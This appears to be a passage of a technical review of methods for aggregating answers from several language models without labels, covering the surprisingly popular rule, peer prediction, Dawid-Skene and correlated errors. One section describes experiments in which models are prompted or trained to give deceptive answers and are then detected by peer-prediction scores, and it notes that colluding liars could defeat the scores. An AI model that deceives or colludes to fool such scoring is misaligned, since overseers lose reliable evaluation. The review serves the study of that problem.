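Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also reversed the surprisingly popular rule, choosing whichever answer was less popular than predicted. On Humanity's Last Exam, the reversed rule was right 80% of the time. On the other datasets it performed at chance. They conclude that the surprise signal points away from the truth on some tasks and so can't serve as a check on correctness. (This reversal is unrelated to the inverse surprisingly popular rule of Ai and colleagues, which works from correlations between answers.)

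We can learn very little about surprise from the 80% (28 of 35 questions). The models do far worse than guessing on these questions, so doing the opposite of almost anything they suggest will look good. Averaged over the five models, a single answer is right 20% of the time, so someone who picked one sample at random and chose the other option would also be right 80% of the time, without asking for any predictions.

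Scores are this low partly because the benchmark includes only candidate questions that leading models got wrong. For yes/no questions, this favors cases where the wrong answer is the tempting one. A user with no answer key wouldn't know that a set of questions had this property, and reversing the rule on an ordinary set would make the results worse.

The preprint also gives conflicting accounts of this dataset. The main text says the surprise signal points away from the truth, but an appendix reports "large gains" from the ordinary rule and counts the dataset as a case where a minority of models knew the answer and foresaw the majority's mistake. With two options, a reversed score of 80% implies an ordinary score of 20%, or seven questions, apart from ties. The main text also gives an accuracy of 5.7%, or two questions, without naming the rule. If that figure is for the pooled majority vote,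 the ordinary rule gets five more questions right than the majority but still does much worse than chance, and both accounts could describe the same results. Neither account shows that a minority knew the answers, since a single random sample also scores 20%.

The paper later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML as *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*. The conference's lay summary repeats the conclusion that polling models usually doesn't make answers more truthful. It doesn't resolve the contradiction, because it mentions neither the reversed rule nor the gains on Humanity's Last Exam.

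### Confidence and predicted popularity

A minority might also win if its members were more confident. Weighting answers by confidence helps in some rows of the table and hurts in others. Using only the most confident answer can be worse, lowering GPT-oss-120B from 12% to 3% on Humanity's Last Exam. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues find that stated confidence correlates only weakly with accuracy, and about as strongly with agreement among the answers. Confidence also rises faster than accuracy, so high values are especially unreliable.

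Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) get a much better result on trivia questions in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. They asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 for an answer and a confidence value, then measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. DeepSeek scored 0.956 and Sonnet scored 0.937. Using agreement with three further samples as the confidence measure gave only 0.765 and 0.790, partly because all three samples repeated the original mistake in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight.

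These figures are imprecise because the questions were easy for the models, which got more than 90% of them right and so made few errors. The researchers also checked every apparent error by hand, which matters because a confident correct answer looks like overconfidence if the answer key marks it wrong. Still, the study is evidence against a general claim that stated confidence is useless. Stated confidence may be informative on ordinary factual questions but not on questions chosen because they mislead models.

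Even good confidence values don't necessarily improve a vote. Meyer and colleagues compare answers to different questions, so a model does well if it is less sure about hard questions than about easy ones. But confidence weights can change a verdict only if voters differ in confidence on the *same* question. If every voter reports 90% on one question and 60% on another, the first verdict deserves more trust, but weighting changes neither. The values also depend on the wording of the request. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers with equivalent prompts, 4% to 9% of the answers crossed an 80% confidence threshold.

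Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that models' predicted vote shares correlated strongly with the actual ones, much more strongly than the models' confidence correlated with accuracy. They describe this as a separation between "social prediction" and truth verification. A simpler explanation may be enough. If models tend to give the same answers, a model can predict the vote well just by assuming that the others will give its own answer, whether or not that answer is right.

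The surprisingly popular rule relies on errors in some respondents' predictions, so it doesn't work when models predict each other's answers well. In the Philadelphia example, the ignorant majority predicts the crowd's answers badly and the informed minority predicts them well. As both groups' predictions approach the actual vote share, the gap between predicted and actual votes shrinks to zero. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest using predicted agreement as a warning instead, and sending some questions to a search tool or a human when the models are likely to share a mistake.

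### Peer prediction

In peer prediction, the models don't have to guess how others will vote. A separate model measures how much one answer helps it predict another. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use this to evaluate and train language models without any correct answers. The method gives three roles to models:

- The source is the participant whose answer is under evaluation.
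- The target is another participant who answered the same question.
- The expert is a model, possibly a very weak one, that estimates how probable the target's answer is, first without the source's answer and then after reading it.

The source's score is the improvement in the expert's prediction:

log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

A language model can compute these quantities directly, because it assigns a probability to any text. If the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 20% at first and 50% after reading the source's answer, the source gets log 2.5, or about 0.92. If the probability falls to 10% instead, the source gets −0.69. The participants take turns as source and target, and the scores are added up over all targets and experts. The experts also get a score, which is highest on average when they report their real probabilities.

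Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium when all participants and experts share the same prior. If all the others are honest, a participant can't expect to raise its score by lying. No other equilibrium gives any agent a higher average score. "Honest" here means that a participant reports its own answer, whether or not that answer is true. A participant that believes a common misconception should report it, and will score well if the others believe it too.

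The proof covers one liar at a time. If several participants coordinate on the same lies, those lies may predict one another very well. Qiu and colleagues list collusion as an open problem.

The scoring formula also has a consequence that goes against their explanation of it. They argue that an informed source can help the expert predict a less informed target, since someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will slip, while an uninformed source can't help with an informed target. But for an expert whose probabilities are consistent, the score equals

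log [ Pr(both answers) / (Pr(source's answer) · Pr(target's answer)) ]

This quantity stays the same when the source and target are swapped, and so does its average, the mutual information between the two answers. Two models would therefore get the same score for predicting each other, regardless of their abilities. Actual scores can differ because real experts are not fully consistent, but the theory gives no reason to expect the better model to score higher.

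With three or more participants, the scores can rank them. Suppose that two models are right 90% of the time on two-option questions and a third is right 60% of the time, with conditional independence and an expert that knows how often each pair agrees. The two strong models agree on 82% of questions, and each earns an average of 0.22 from the other. A strong and a weak model agree on 58%, which earns each of them 0.013. The totals are about 0.235 for each strong model and 0.026 for the weak one. (The published algorithm also pairs each participant with itself, which rewards answers that the expert found unlikely. This example leaves those rounds out.)

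Now suppose that only one model is strong, and that the other two, each right 60% of the time, always give the same answer as each other. These two predict each other perfectly, and each gets log 2, or 0.69, from doing so. Their totals are 0.71 each, while the strong model gets 0.026. The score ranks the strong model last because it increases with whatever the answers have in common, including shared mistakes.

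Whether the scores measure accuracy depends heavily on conditional independence. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025), which proposes a related scheme, justifies this assumption on the grounds that its models run and process their inputs separately. That is not sufficient, because two copies of the same model can run on different computers and still make the same mistakes.

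### Honest and deceptive participants

Qiu and colleagues tested whether the scores can distinguish honest models from deceptive ones. The participants in each test were copies of one model, either Gemma2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma2-27B, and differed only in whether their prompt asked for honest or deceptive answers. The experts ranged from 135 million to 7 billion parameters. The questions came from a collection of 37,079 across 85 subjects, with the answer options removed so that participants had to write their answers in full.

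A logistic regression then converted each participant's score into a probability that it had been honest. The comparison method, which asked the expert to judge the quality of each answer directly, did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the expert's size. Peer prediction improved as the size difference grew, and worked well even when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert.

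A weak expert can succeed here without being able to find the right answer, because it only has to detect that some answers make others more predictable, for example because they reach the same conclusion or use the same argument. A direct judge has to assess whether an answer is true, and a stronger model can write a falsehood that the judge accepts.

The experiment somewhat favors the method, though. Honest copies of one model tend to give similar answers because they share the same knowledge and mistakes. A liar among them is likely to stand out, so counting how many of the other answers each one matches might also find it. Comparing peer prediction with a direct judge doesn't show how much the expert's probabilities add beyond that count.

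In a second experiment, Qiu and colleagues used the scores to train a model. They first lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then collected answers from four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive, and scored these answers with a 135-million-parameter expert. Training the model on 120,000 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer, recovered most of the lost accuracy, and more than training with a 7-billion-parameter judge did.

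The deceptively trained model had latent knowledge in a clear sense, because it had recently been able to state the right answers. The scores helped restore that ability without an answer key. But the other three copies presumably already gave those answers, so the scores mainly had to separate their answers from the deceptive ones. The experiment doesn't test whether peer prediction can find the right answer when most participants get it wrong.

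In a separate comparison of Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, the larger models received higher scores, although none had been trained on the scoring rule. Scores also correlated positively with accuracy across subjects. This is evidence that the method can rank models without such training, even though the theorem only covers participants that respond to the incentive.

### The number of participants

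Models with different training data won't share a prior, so Qiu and colleagues prove a second theorem for participants and experts whose priors vary. It uses a slightly different way of combining the experts, and it guarantees that lying can gain a participant at most ε, with probability 1 − δ, if the number of participants and the number of experts are each at least

(16C/ε) · log(C/ε + |A|/δ)

Here |A| is the number of possible answers. C is the sum of two limits, both on a logarithmic scale: how far one answer can change the probability of another, and how far the agents' prior probabilities can differ. A large and varied group helps because a lie that suits one expert's beliefs is unlikely to suit most of them.

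With four possible answers, each limit set to 1 (a factor of about 2.7), ε at 0.1 and δ at 5%, the formula requires about 1,470 participants and the same number of experts. The training experiment used four participants and one expert, so its success doesn't follow from this guarantee.

The experiments show the predicted trend on a small scale. The scores distinguished honest from deceptive participants better with more participants. Groups of experts also tended to beat their best single member, and the advantage grew with group size when smaller experts had more weight. But in each test, all the participants were copies of one model. Adding copies can make the honest pattern easier to see without adding different knowledge, so the trend may not carry over to a panel whose members share a misconception.

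### Scoring respondents and choosing answers

Peer prediction gives each participant a score on each question. One could then select the answer with the highest score, much as Qiu and colleagues do when they build their training pairs. On bare two-option answers, however, this often just selects the majority answer. Suppose that three models answer A and two answer B, and that the expert expects any two models to agree 82% of the time. Each agreement then adds 0.49 to a model's score and each disagreement subtracts 1.02. A model that answered A agrees with two others and disagrees with two, for a total of −1.1. A model that answered B agrees with one and disagrees with three, for a total of −2.6, so the rule selects A, as a majority vote would.

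Longer answers give the expert more information, because one participant's reasoning can make another's answer more predictable even when their conclusions differ. Averaging the scores over many questions also estimates how much each model's answers have in common with the others', which a single tally can't do. These averages could be used as weights in a vote, but models that make the same mistakes would then get too much weight.

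## Inferring each model's reliability from agreement

A weighted vote requires knowing each model's accuracy, and measuring accuracy normally requires an answer key. Agreement between models can sometimes replace the key. If models make mistakes independently, the truth is the only systematic reason for their answers to match, so a model that often agrees with the others is probably often right.

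Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed this idea for patient records, where an entry may be wrong and nobody has the patient's true response to check it against. They faced a circular problem. With the right answers, one could count each observer's errors, and with the error rates, one could work out which answers are probably right. Their method alternates between the two:

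1. Guess the right answers, usually by majority vote.
2. Estimate each observer's error rates by comparing their answers with the guess.
3. Use those error rates to calculate how probable each possible answer is on every question.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting each possible answer in proportion to its probability, until the numbers settle.

This procedure is a form of expectation-maximization (EM). A round never lowers the probability that the statistical model assigns to the recorded answers. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) warn in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* that the procedure can still settle on a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall, especially if the first guess is bad.

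The Dawid-Skene model describes each observer by a confusion matrix, a table of how likely the observer is to give each answer for each right answer. That detail helps when errors are lopsided. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports that Dawid-Skene beats a majority vote by 3.0 to 3.5 points when no annotators are adversarial, and by 8.7 to 10.8 points when annotators miss positives more often than they raise false alarms. But the matrices get large. As *Best-of-∞* (2025) points out, answers to AIME problems are integers from 0 to 999, so each matrix would need 1,000 rows. For multiple-choice questions, shuffling the options on every question makes the letters meaningless, so a single accuracy can replace each model's matrix.

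### Three models without an answer key

Suppose that three models answer yes/no questions with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, and that they err independently. Code yes as +1 and no as −1, and define

b = 2 × accuracy − 1

A model that guesses has a b of 0, and a model that is always right has a b of 1. The three models here have b values of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2.

Now multiply two models' answers to the same question. The product is +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree, so computing it takes no answer key. Its average over many questions approaches

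bᵢ · bⱼ

This holds because each answer is the truth times a sign that is +1 when the model is right and −1 when it is wrong. Multiplying two models' answers squares the truth, which gives 1 whether the truth is +1 or −1, so only the two signs remain. Model i's sign averages bᵢ, and because the models err independently, the average of the product is the product of the averages.

The strong model's product with each weak model is therefore 0.16, and the weak models' product with each other is 0.04. In terms of raw agreement, these are 58% and 52%. Someone who knows only the three products can solve for the strong model:

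b₁² = (0.16 × 0.16) / 0.04 = 0.64

So b₁ is 0.8 and the first model's accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 60% for each of the others. Two models wouldn't be enough, since a single product can't determine two accuracies.

Parisi and colleagues prove a more general version, in which one answer may be more common than the other and a model may be more accurate when the correct answer is yes than when it is no. They use covariances instead of plain products. An uneven mix of answers shrinks all the covariances by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking of the models.

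Bayes' rule then turns the accuracies into weights. A model of accuracy x is x/(1 − x) times as likely to say yes when yes is right as when no is right. For independent models these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add, which gives the log-odds weights. With K options, the probability of any particular wrong answer is (1 − x)/(K − 1), which is why the general formula has an extra factor of K − 1.

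In the example, the weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The strong model outweighs the other two combined, so the weighted vote always follows it and is right 90% of the time, compared with 79.2% for a majority vote. This gain of 10.8 points requires no answer key, but it comes entirely from identifying the best model. With three models and two options, a vote with positive weights either follows one model or gives the same result as a majority vote.

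Larger panels leave more room for improvement. With three models at 60% accuracy and two at 80%, the plain vote scores 81.5% and the weighted vote 84.7%, compared with 80% for the best single model. The weighted vote follows the two strong models when they agree and the majority of the weak models when they don't. Ai and colleagues prove that, under independence, the best weighted vote beats every member unless one model's weight is at least as large as all the others' combined.

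EM, which Dawid and Skene describe as "slow but sure", reaches the same accuracies as the direct calculation but takes longer. Its first estimates, 82%, 76% and 76%, come from comparing each model with the majority vote. They overrate the weak models because each model is scored against a majority that includes its own vote. Further rounds correct this, but it takes hundreds of them to bring the strong model's estimate within one percentage point of 90%.

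These calculations used exact agreement rates. With 1,000 questions, each measured product has a standard error of about 0.03, nearly as large as the 0.04 in the denominator. If the two weak models' product were measured as 0.07, the strong model's estimated accuracy would be only 80%. If it were measured as 0.02, b₁ would be greater than 1, which is impossible. Models that do little better than chance therefore need to be compared on thousands of questions before their agreement is informative.

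### When two of the models are copies

Now suppose the two weak models always give the same answer. Each is still right 60% of the time, and the strong model hasn't changed.

| | Independent weak models | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the strong model with each weak one | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Product of the two weak models | 0.04 | 1 |
| Estimated accuracy of the strong model | 90% | 58% |
| Estimated accuracy of each weak model | 60% | 100% |
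| Actual accuracy of a majority vote | 79.2% | 60% |
| Actual accuracy of the weighted vote | 90% | 60% |

The calculation attributes all agreement to the truth, so it rates the copies as perfect. The strong model disagrees with them 42% of the time, so it gets a rating of 58%. The weighted vote then follows the copies, as the majority vote did. The wrong accuracies fit the three products exactly, so nothing in the data indicates an error.

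A fourth model makes it possible to check for independence, because there are then six products but only four accuracies to fit them. The four models can be split into two pairs in three ways. If the models are independent, multiplying the two pairs' products gives b₁b₂b₃b₄ for every split. If an independent model with an accuracy of 80% joins the panel with the copies, the split that pairs the copies gives 0.48 × 1 = 0.48, while the other two give 0.16 × 0.12 ≈ 0.02. This mismatch shows that some of the models are not independent. However, if all four models are equally accurate and every pair has the same amount of extra agreement, all the splits match and the check misses the dependence.

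Parisi and colleagues study a related case, in which the outputs of a "cartel" of classifiers track some target other than the truth. They weight the classifiers by the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix, which is roughly the pattern that explains most of the agreement. If the cartel's target is unrelated to the truth, this pattern comes from whichever group has the larger sum of b², with each group's b measured against its own target. Two perfect copies have a sum of 2. An honest model that is right 80% of the time contributes 0.36, so it takes six such models to outweigh the pair.

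In simulations with 100 classifiers, a third of them in the cartel, the eigenvector method clearly beat a majority vote. EM sometimes converged to a poor solution when initialized with the majority vote, and did better when initialized with the eigenvector method's predictions. So a larger panel can withstand some coordinated error if enough of its members err independently.

### Consistently right or consistently wrong

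If all three models reversed every answer, they would agree as often as before. Their b values would change from 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2 to −0.8, −0.2 and −0.2, but the product for each pair would stay the same. The calculation above used the positive square root of 0.64, which is 0.8, but −0.8 is also a square root. On two-option questions, we therefore can't tell from agreement alone whether the models' accuracies are 90%, 60% and 60% or 10%, 40% and 40%.

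Settling the matter requires an assumption. Parisi and colleagues suggest assuming that most classifiers are better than random. Ai and colleagues assume that every model is at least as accurate as guessing. EM implicitly relies on a similar assumption when it starts from the majority vote.

The assumption that models do better than chance can fail. On the yes/no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the models that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested were right about 20% of the time. If five such models erred independently, any two would agree on 68% of the questions, the same as if each were right 80% of the time. A method that makes this assumption would estimate their accuracy at 80%, and adding questions would make that estimate look more certain.

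*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that with three or more options, agreement can determine the models' accuracies without ambiguity, even if every model does worse than guessing. The proof assumes that the models are independent, that their wrong answers are spread evenly over the incorrect options, and that at least three models have accuracies different from 1/K, where K is the number of options.

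Three-way agreement can distinguish between accuracy levels that produce the same pairwise agreement. On four-option questions, any two models agree 28% of the time, whether each model's accuracy is 40% or 10%. But three models all agree on 8.8% of the questions if their accuracy is 40%, and on 8.2% if it is 10%.

The assumption that errors are spread evenly over the wrong options fails on the questions that cause the most trouble. If one wrong option is especially tempting, most errors land on it, and the question behaves like one with two options. Shuffling the options doesn't solve this, because it spreads a model's errors evenly over the letters only across a whole benchmark. Two models that choose the same wrong option still give the same letter on that question.

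### Agreement in place of predictions

Ai and colleagues apply these ideas to language models in the May 2026 revision of their study. One of their methods, OW-L, finds the accuracies whose predicted agreement rates best fit the measured ones, then uses log-odds weights. This extends the three-model calculation to a panel of any size. Another method, OW-I, uses a third rule's verdicts as a provisional answer key and estimates each model's accuracy against it.

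The third rule is the inverse surprisingly popular rule. Like the version of the original rule that Ai and colleagues test, it predicts votes from past agreement. For example, if model 2 has answered A on 70% of the questions where model 1 answered A, then an A from model 1 predicts an A from model 2 with 70% probability. The inverse rule instead uses the prediction that would apply if model 1 had given the other answer.

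On two-option questions, the algebra reduces both rules to weighted votes. If the agreement rates are exact and no model favors either letter, then model j's vote counts as

- 1 − bⱼ × (the average b of the other models) under the original rule
- 1 + bⱼ × (the average b of the other models) under the inverse rule

If every model on a panel of three or more is at least as good as guessing, the original rule gives better models less weight and the inverse rule gives them more.

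This helps to explain the main theorem, which ranks the inverse rule above the majority vote and the majority vote above the original rule. The theorem assumes that the models' answers are conditionally independent and that no model does worse than guessing. It ranks the rules by the right answer's expected margin, which is how far its score exceeds an even split on average. A larger expected margin doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. For the panel with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, the expected margin is 0.684 under the inverse rule, 0.6 under the majority vote and 0.516 under the original rule. All three rules are still right 79.2% of the time, because no model gets enough weight to overrule the other two.

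The inverse rule's weights lie between 1 and 2, so on a panel of four it can't overturn a three-to-one vote either and can only break two-to-two ties. Ai and colleagues simulated four models with accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on two-option questions. They report an accuracy of 85.1% for a majority vote with random tie-breaks, 90.5% for the inverse rule and 91.4% for the best possible weights. Such a panel ties on 21% of questions, and the inverse rule's entire gain over the majority vote comes from breaking those ties.

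Ai and colleagues also extend the theorem to questions that vary in difficulty, which makes models succeed and fail together. The extension still assumes that, on each question, the models answer independently, the right answer is at least as probable as any other, and the wrong answers are equally probable. This excludes any question on which most of the models choose the same wrong answer. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) calls even the basic independence assumption implausible for language models, because they share training text, architectures and prompt templates.

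### What the weights gain on real questions

Ai and colleagues tested the rules on three datasets. The models chose the better response in each of 56,380 pairs from UltraFeedback and answered 109,820 four-option questions from MMLU. The third dataset came from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends health messages to mothers, and the models predicted whether each of 11,785 women would listen to the next message. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for a panel of GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4, all of which newer models now outperform.

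| Rule | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.21 | 89.32 | 85.24 |
| Surprisingly popular, from agreement | 72.25 | 88.26 | 84.60 |
| Dawid-Skene | 73.08 | 90.10 | 85.49 |
| Inverse surprisingly popular | 73.26 | 90.01 | 85.78 |
| Weighted vote (OW-L) | 73.66 | 90.37 | 85.78 |
| Best single model | 73.14 | 91.02 | 85.32 |

OW-L scores between 0.5 and 1.5 points higher than the majority vote. The datasets are large enough that these gains are unlikely to be due to chance. On UltraFeedback, for example, OW-L corrected 2,545 of the majority vote's errors and introduced 1,727 new ones.

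On MMLU, however, GPT-4o alone outperforms all of the combinations. The same is true of all eight panels that include GPT-4o. If the models were independent, the best weighted vote should have beaten GPT-4o here, because GPT-4o's log-odds weight is smaller than the other three models' weights combined. It seems more likely that the models share errors than that the estimated weights are very inaccurate, but at least one must be true.

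On UltraFeedback, replacing the 8-billion-parameter Llama with a 1-billion-parameter one leaves OW-L's score at exactly 73.66%, which suggests that Llama's vote never affected the outcome. With three effective voters and two options, OW-L must have followed either one model or a plain majority of GPT-4o, Qwen and Phi-4. It beat the best single model, so it must have excluded Llama without using labels and followed the majority of the other three.

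Ai and colleagues also tried all 16 panels that take either the stronger or the weaker model from each of the four families, on three datasets. OW-L beats the majority vote in 47 of the 48 comparisons, and Dawid-Skene beats it in 46. The largest gain is on ARMMAN, where OW-L raises the score of a panel of Phi-4 and three weak models from 70.10% to 84.30%. OW-L scores exactly 84.30% on all four ARMMAN panels that contain both Phi-4 and GPT-3.5, so it was probably just following Phi-4. As in the three-model example, the gain comes from finding the best model.

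The one failure involves the same behavior. On three ARMMAN panels that contain GPT-3.5 and Phi-4-mini, OW-L scores the same 74.48%, apparently because it follows one of those two models. One of the panels also contains Qwen2.5-14B, which is right about 85% of the time by itself, yet OW-L scores half a point below the majority vote there.

On UltraFeedback, the original surprisingly popular rule does better than a majority vote on 15 of the 16 panels, although the theorem predicts that it should do worse. On all but the strongest panel, it comes within about 0.1 points of the inverse rule. Position bias is a plausible reason. On ARMMAN, for example, GPT-3.5 chose option A 76% of the time and Qwen2.5-3B only 21% of the time. Both rules subtract each option's expected votes, so both partly correct for this bias, which the theory assumes is absent. If so, much of the gain on the weaker panels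 comes from removing a preference for certain letters and is weak evidence about which models know more.

Ai and colleagues report a much larger gain on a "hard" subset of MMLU, where OW-L scores 24.79% and the majority vote 17.23%. The subset consists of 13,886 questions on which at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option. The right answer can get at most two votes on these questions, so a majority vote can choose it only through a random tie-break. A score of 17.23% therefore means that the right answer was tied on about 34% of the subset. If OW-L gained only on those questions, it broke about 72% of the ties correctly, well above the 50% expected by chance. But identifying the subset requires the answer key, and the gain on the full benchmark is 1.05 points.

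### Dawid-Skene with more information

Rozza and colleagues show that much depends on what the models supply besides an answer. They combined nine models with up to 3 billion parameters on 1,560 questions in science, law, mathematics and everyday reasoning. They recorded each model's probability for each option on multiple-choice questions and took eight samples per model on mathematics problems. Their version of Dawid-Skene estimates one reliability per model from these distributions.

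The majority vote scores about 63%. Adding up the full distributions with equal weights gains 8.4 points, and estimating the weights from agreement gains another 5.5, to reach 76.9%. This is 2.0 points better than the best single model (95% interval 0.5 to 3.6). Weights fitted to labeled questions do not do significantly better than weights estimated from agreement, which is good evidence that agreement can replace labels for setting the weights.

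The larger of the two gains comes from a new input, the models' probability distributions over the answers. Suppose that three models vote for A, C and D respectively, each giving its choice a probability of 50% and B 40%. B has the highest total probability even though no model votes for it. Summing the distributions can therefore recover latent knowledge that no model's vote reveals.

Rozza and colleagues also found that when they gave the method only single answers, a degenerate solution had a higher likelihood than the one EM usually found. Searching harder for the best fit would therefore have made the results worse.

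Bayesian versions of Dawid-Skene add prior beliefs about the error rates. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025), for example, gives each row of a classifier's confusion matrix a Dirichlet prior, which is a probability distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. A prior prevents a handful of chance agreements from producing an accuracy estimate of 100%. It does much less to correct for the copies, because their agreement over thousands of questions outweighs any moderate prior.

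Yao, Mathew and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach Towards Crowdsourcing the Truths from LLMs*, extend the model to open-ended questions. They treat each language model's answer probabilities as noisy evidence of truth, estimate its reliability and calibration together, and account for how the answers relate in meaning. On three question-answering datasets, they report identifying true answers and abstaining from false ones better than existing methods. Like Rozza and colleagues, they use more than the recorded answers, so their results don't show how well agreement alone would work.

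The method is riskier when the "observers" are all the same model. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests that each observer could be a model or a variant of a prompt, but prompt variants of one model may behave like copies of each other. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) examines repeated judgments from the same model and finds strong correlations between them in every condition. These correlations make a standard Dawid-Skene-style statistical model overconfident and biased. The paper proposes adding one parameter to account for the correlation.

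### Panels with similar accuracies

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) finds almost no benefit from Dawid-Skene. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged how sentences relate logically in 1,000 items from each of three datasets. The majority opinion of 100 human annotators served as the answer key. Dawid-Skene scored 70.7% against 72.0% for the majority vote on the first dataset, 77.6% against 77.7% on the second, and 89.5% against 88.7% on the third. On a fourth task, in which the models chose the better of two responses, both methods scored 92.7%.

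The tested methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote's score and the score that simulated independent models with the same error patterns would reach. Kohli attributes this shortfall to errors the models share. Weighting by the models' true accuracies did not help much either.

The panel's composition probably also contributed. On the first dataset, the nine accuracies range only from 64% to 72%, so even the correct weights are similar, and a weighted vote would rarely differ from a plain one. Ai and colleagues' largest gains came from panels that mixed one good model with several poor ones. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) uses a plain majority vote for its eleven models for a related reason, citing earlier annotation studies in which voting beat Dawid-Skene for groups of 10 to 20 fairly good annotators. When reliability differs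 so little, a more complex aggregation model can fit noise.

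## When models share their errors

Inferring models' reliability from their agreement works as long as they agree mainly because they are right. If they all give the same wrong answer to a question, nothing in those answers reveals the error.

### Unanimous answers

Suppose five models all answer A on two questions, and A is right on one and wrong on the other. A rule that uses only the models' answers has the same input both times, so it gives the same answer with the same confidence. Answers to other questions may change how much we should trust a unanimous A, but they change it equally for both questions.

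Denisov-Blanch and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from correlated errors, but the conclusion also holds when errors are independent. If five independent models each answer two-option questions correctly 70% of the time, all five will be wrong on about 0.24% of the questions (0.3⁵). No rule can identify those questions from the answers alone. Correlated errors make such cases more common.

Their version also covers all "internal signals", which is too broad, because confidence reports and written reasoning can differ even when the answers don't.

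Unanimity can still be strong evidence. The five independent models are all correct on 16.8% of questions, and when they agree unanimously, their answer is correct 98.6% of the time. If the five models are copies of one another, every answer is unanimous and only 70% are correct. A user who sees five identical answers to one question can't tell whether they came from independent models or copies.

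Models give the same wrong answer often enough to matter in practice. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports that, across four panels of three models, all three gave the same wrong answer to an average of 5.9% of clinical questions when they answered from memory and 6.5% when they also had retrieved documents. The rate was 9.0% for a panel of high-capacity open models with documents.

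### The effective number of models

A standard formula converts error correlation into a number of independent models. Score each model 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong. For M independent models of accuracy a, the share of right votes has a variance of a(1 − a)/M. If every pair of models has an error correlation of ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (M − 1)ρ. An independent panel would have the same variance if its size were

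M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

This is the effective number of models. Fifteen models with a correlation of 0.5 count as 15/8, or about 1.9. A hundred count as 1.98, and the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here, however many models are added.

Kohli's nine judges have an average correlation of 0.39, so they count as about 2.2 independent models. The first five alone count as 2.0. Kohli concludes that no panel of current models can exceed about 2.6, but this assumes that any further models would be as correlated as these nine. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) warns that the ceiling holds only for interchangeable models.

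The formula describes how much the vote share fluctuates, which doesn't determine how often the vote is right. Consider two panels of 15 models that answer two-option questions. On both panels, each model is right 70% of the time and the correlation is 0.5, so both count as 1.9 models.

- On one panel, the models all copy a single answer on a random half of the questions and answer independently on the other half. A majority vote is right 82.5% of the time.
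- On the other, every model is right on 54% of the questions. On the rest, each model is independently right 35% of the time. A majority vote is right only 59% of the time, which is worse than a single model.

*Odds Law* (2026) explains the difference. As a panel of interchangeable models grows, its error rate approaches the share of questions on which each member is more likely to be wrong than right. That share is 15% for the copying panel and 46% for the other. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses the effective number in a bell-curve approximation of the vote's accuracy. This gives about 72% for both panels, which is too low for the copying panel and too high for the other.

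A single correlation also hides differences between pairs of models. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, analyzed 174,384 votes by 28 models on four yes/no screening tasks. Their model of committee voting fit the data with an R² of 0.840 (1 is a perfect fit) when it treated errors as independent, and 0.967 when it used the full matrix of correlations. But measuring error correlations requires knowing which answers are wrong, so this improvement depends on an answer key.

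### How often two models make the same mistake

Error correlation measures whether models fail on the same questions. On multiple-choice questions, researchers can also measure whether two models pick the same wrong option when both fail. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this agreement on two public leaderboards, HuggingFace and Helm, and used a regression to relate it to the models' developers, architectures and accuracy.

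| | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Average agreement when both models are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Effect of having the same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of having the same base architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Effect of both models being one standard deviation above average in accuracy | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

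The random baseline is lower on HuggingFace because most of its questions have ten options. Every pair of models on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than the baseline rate. In a separate test, 20 models rated how well résumés fit job descriptions, and their deviations from human ratings were also strongly correlated.

Some pairs of models make almost the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between them. A panel of models from different companies may therefore contain near-duplicates.

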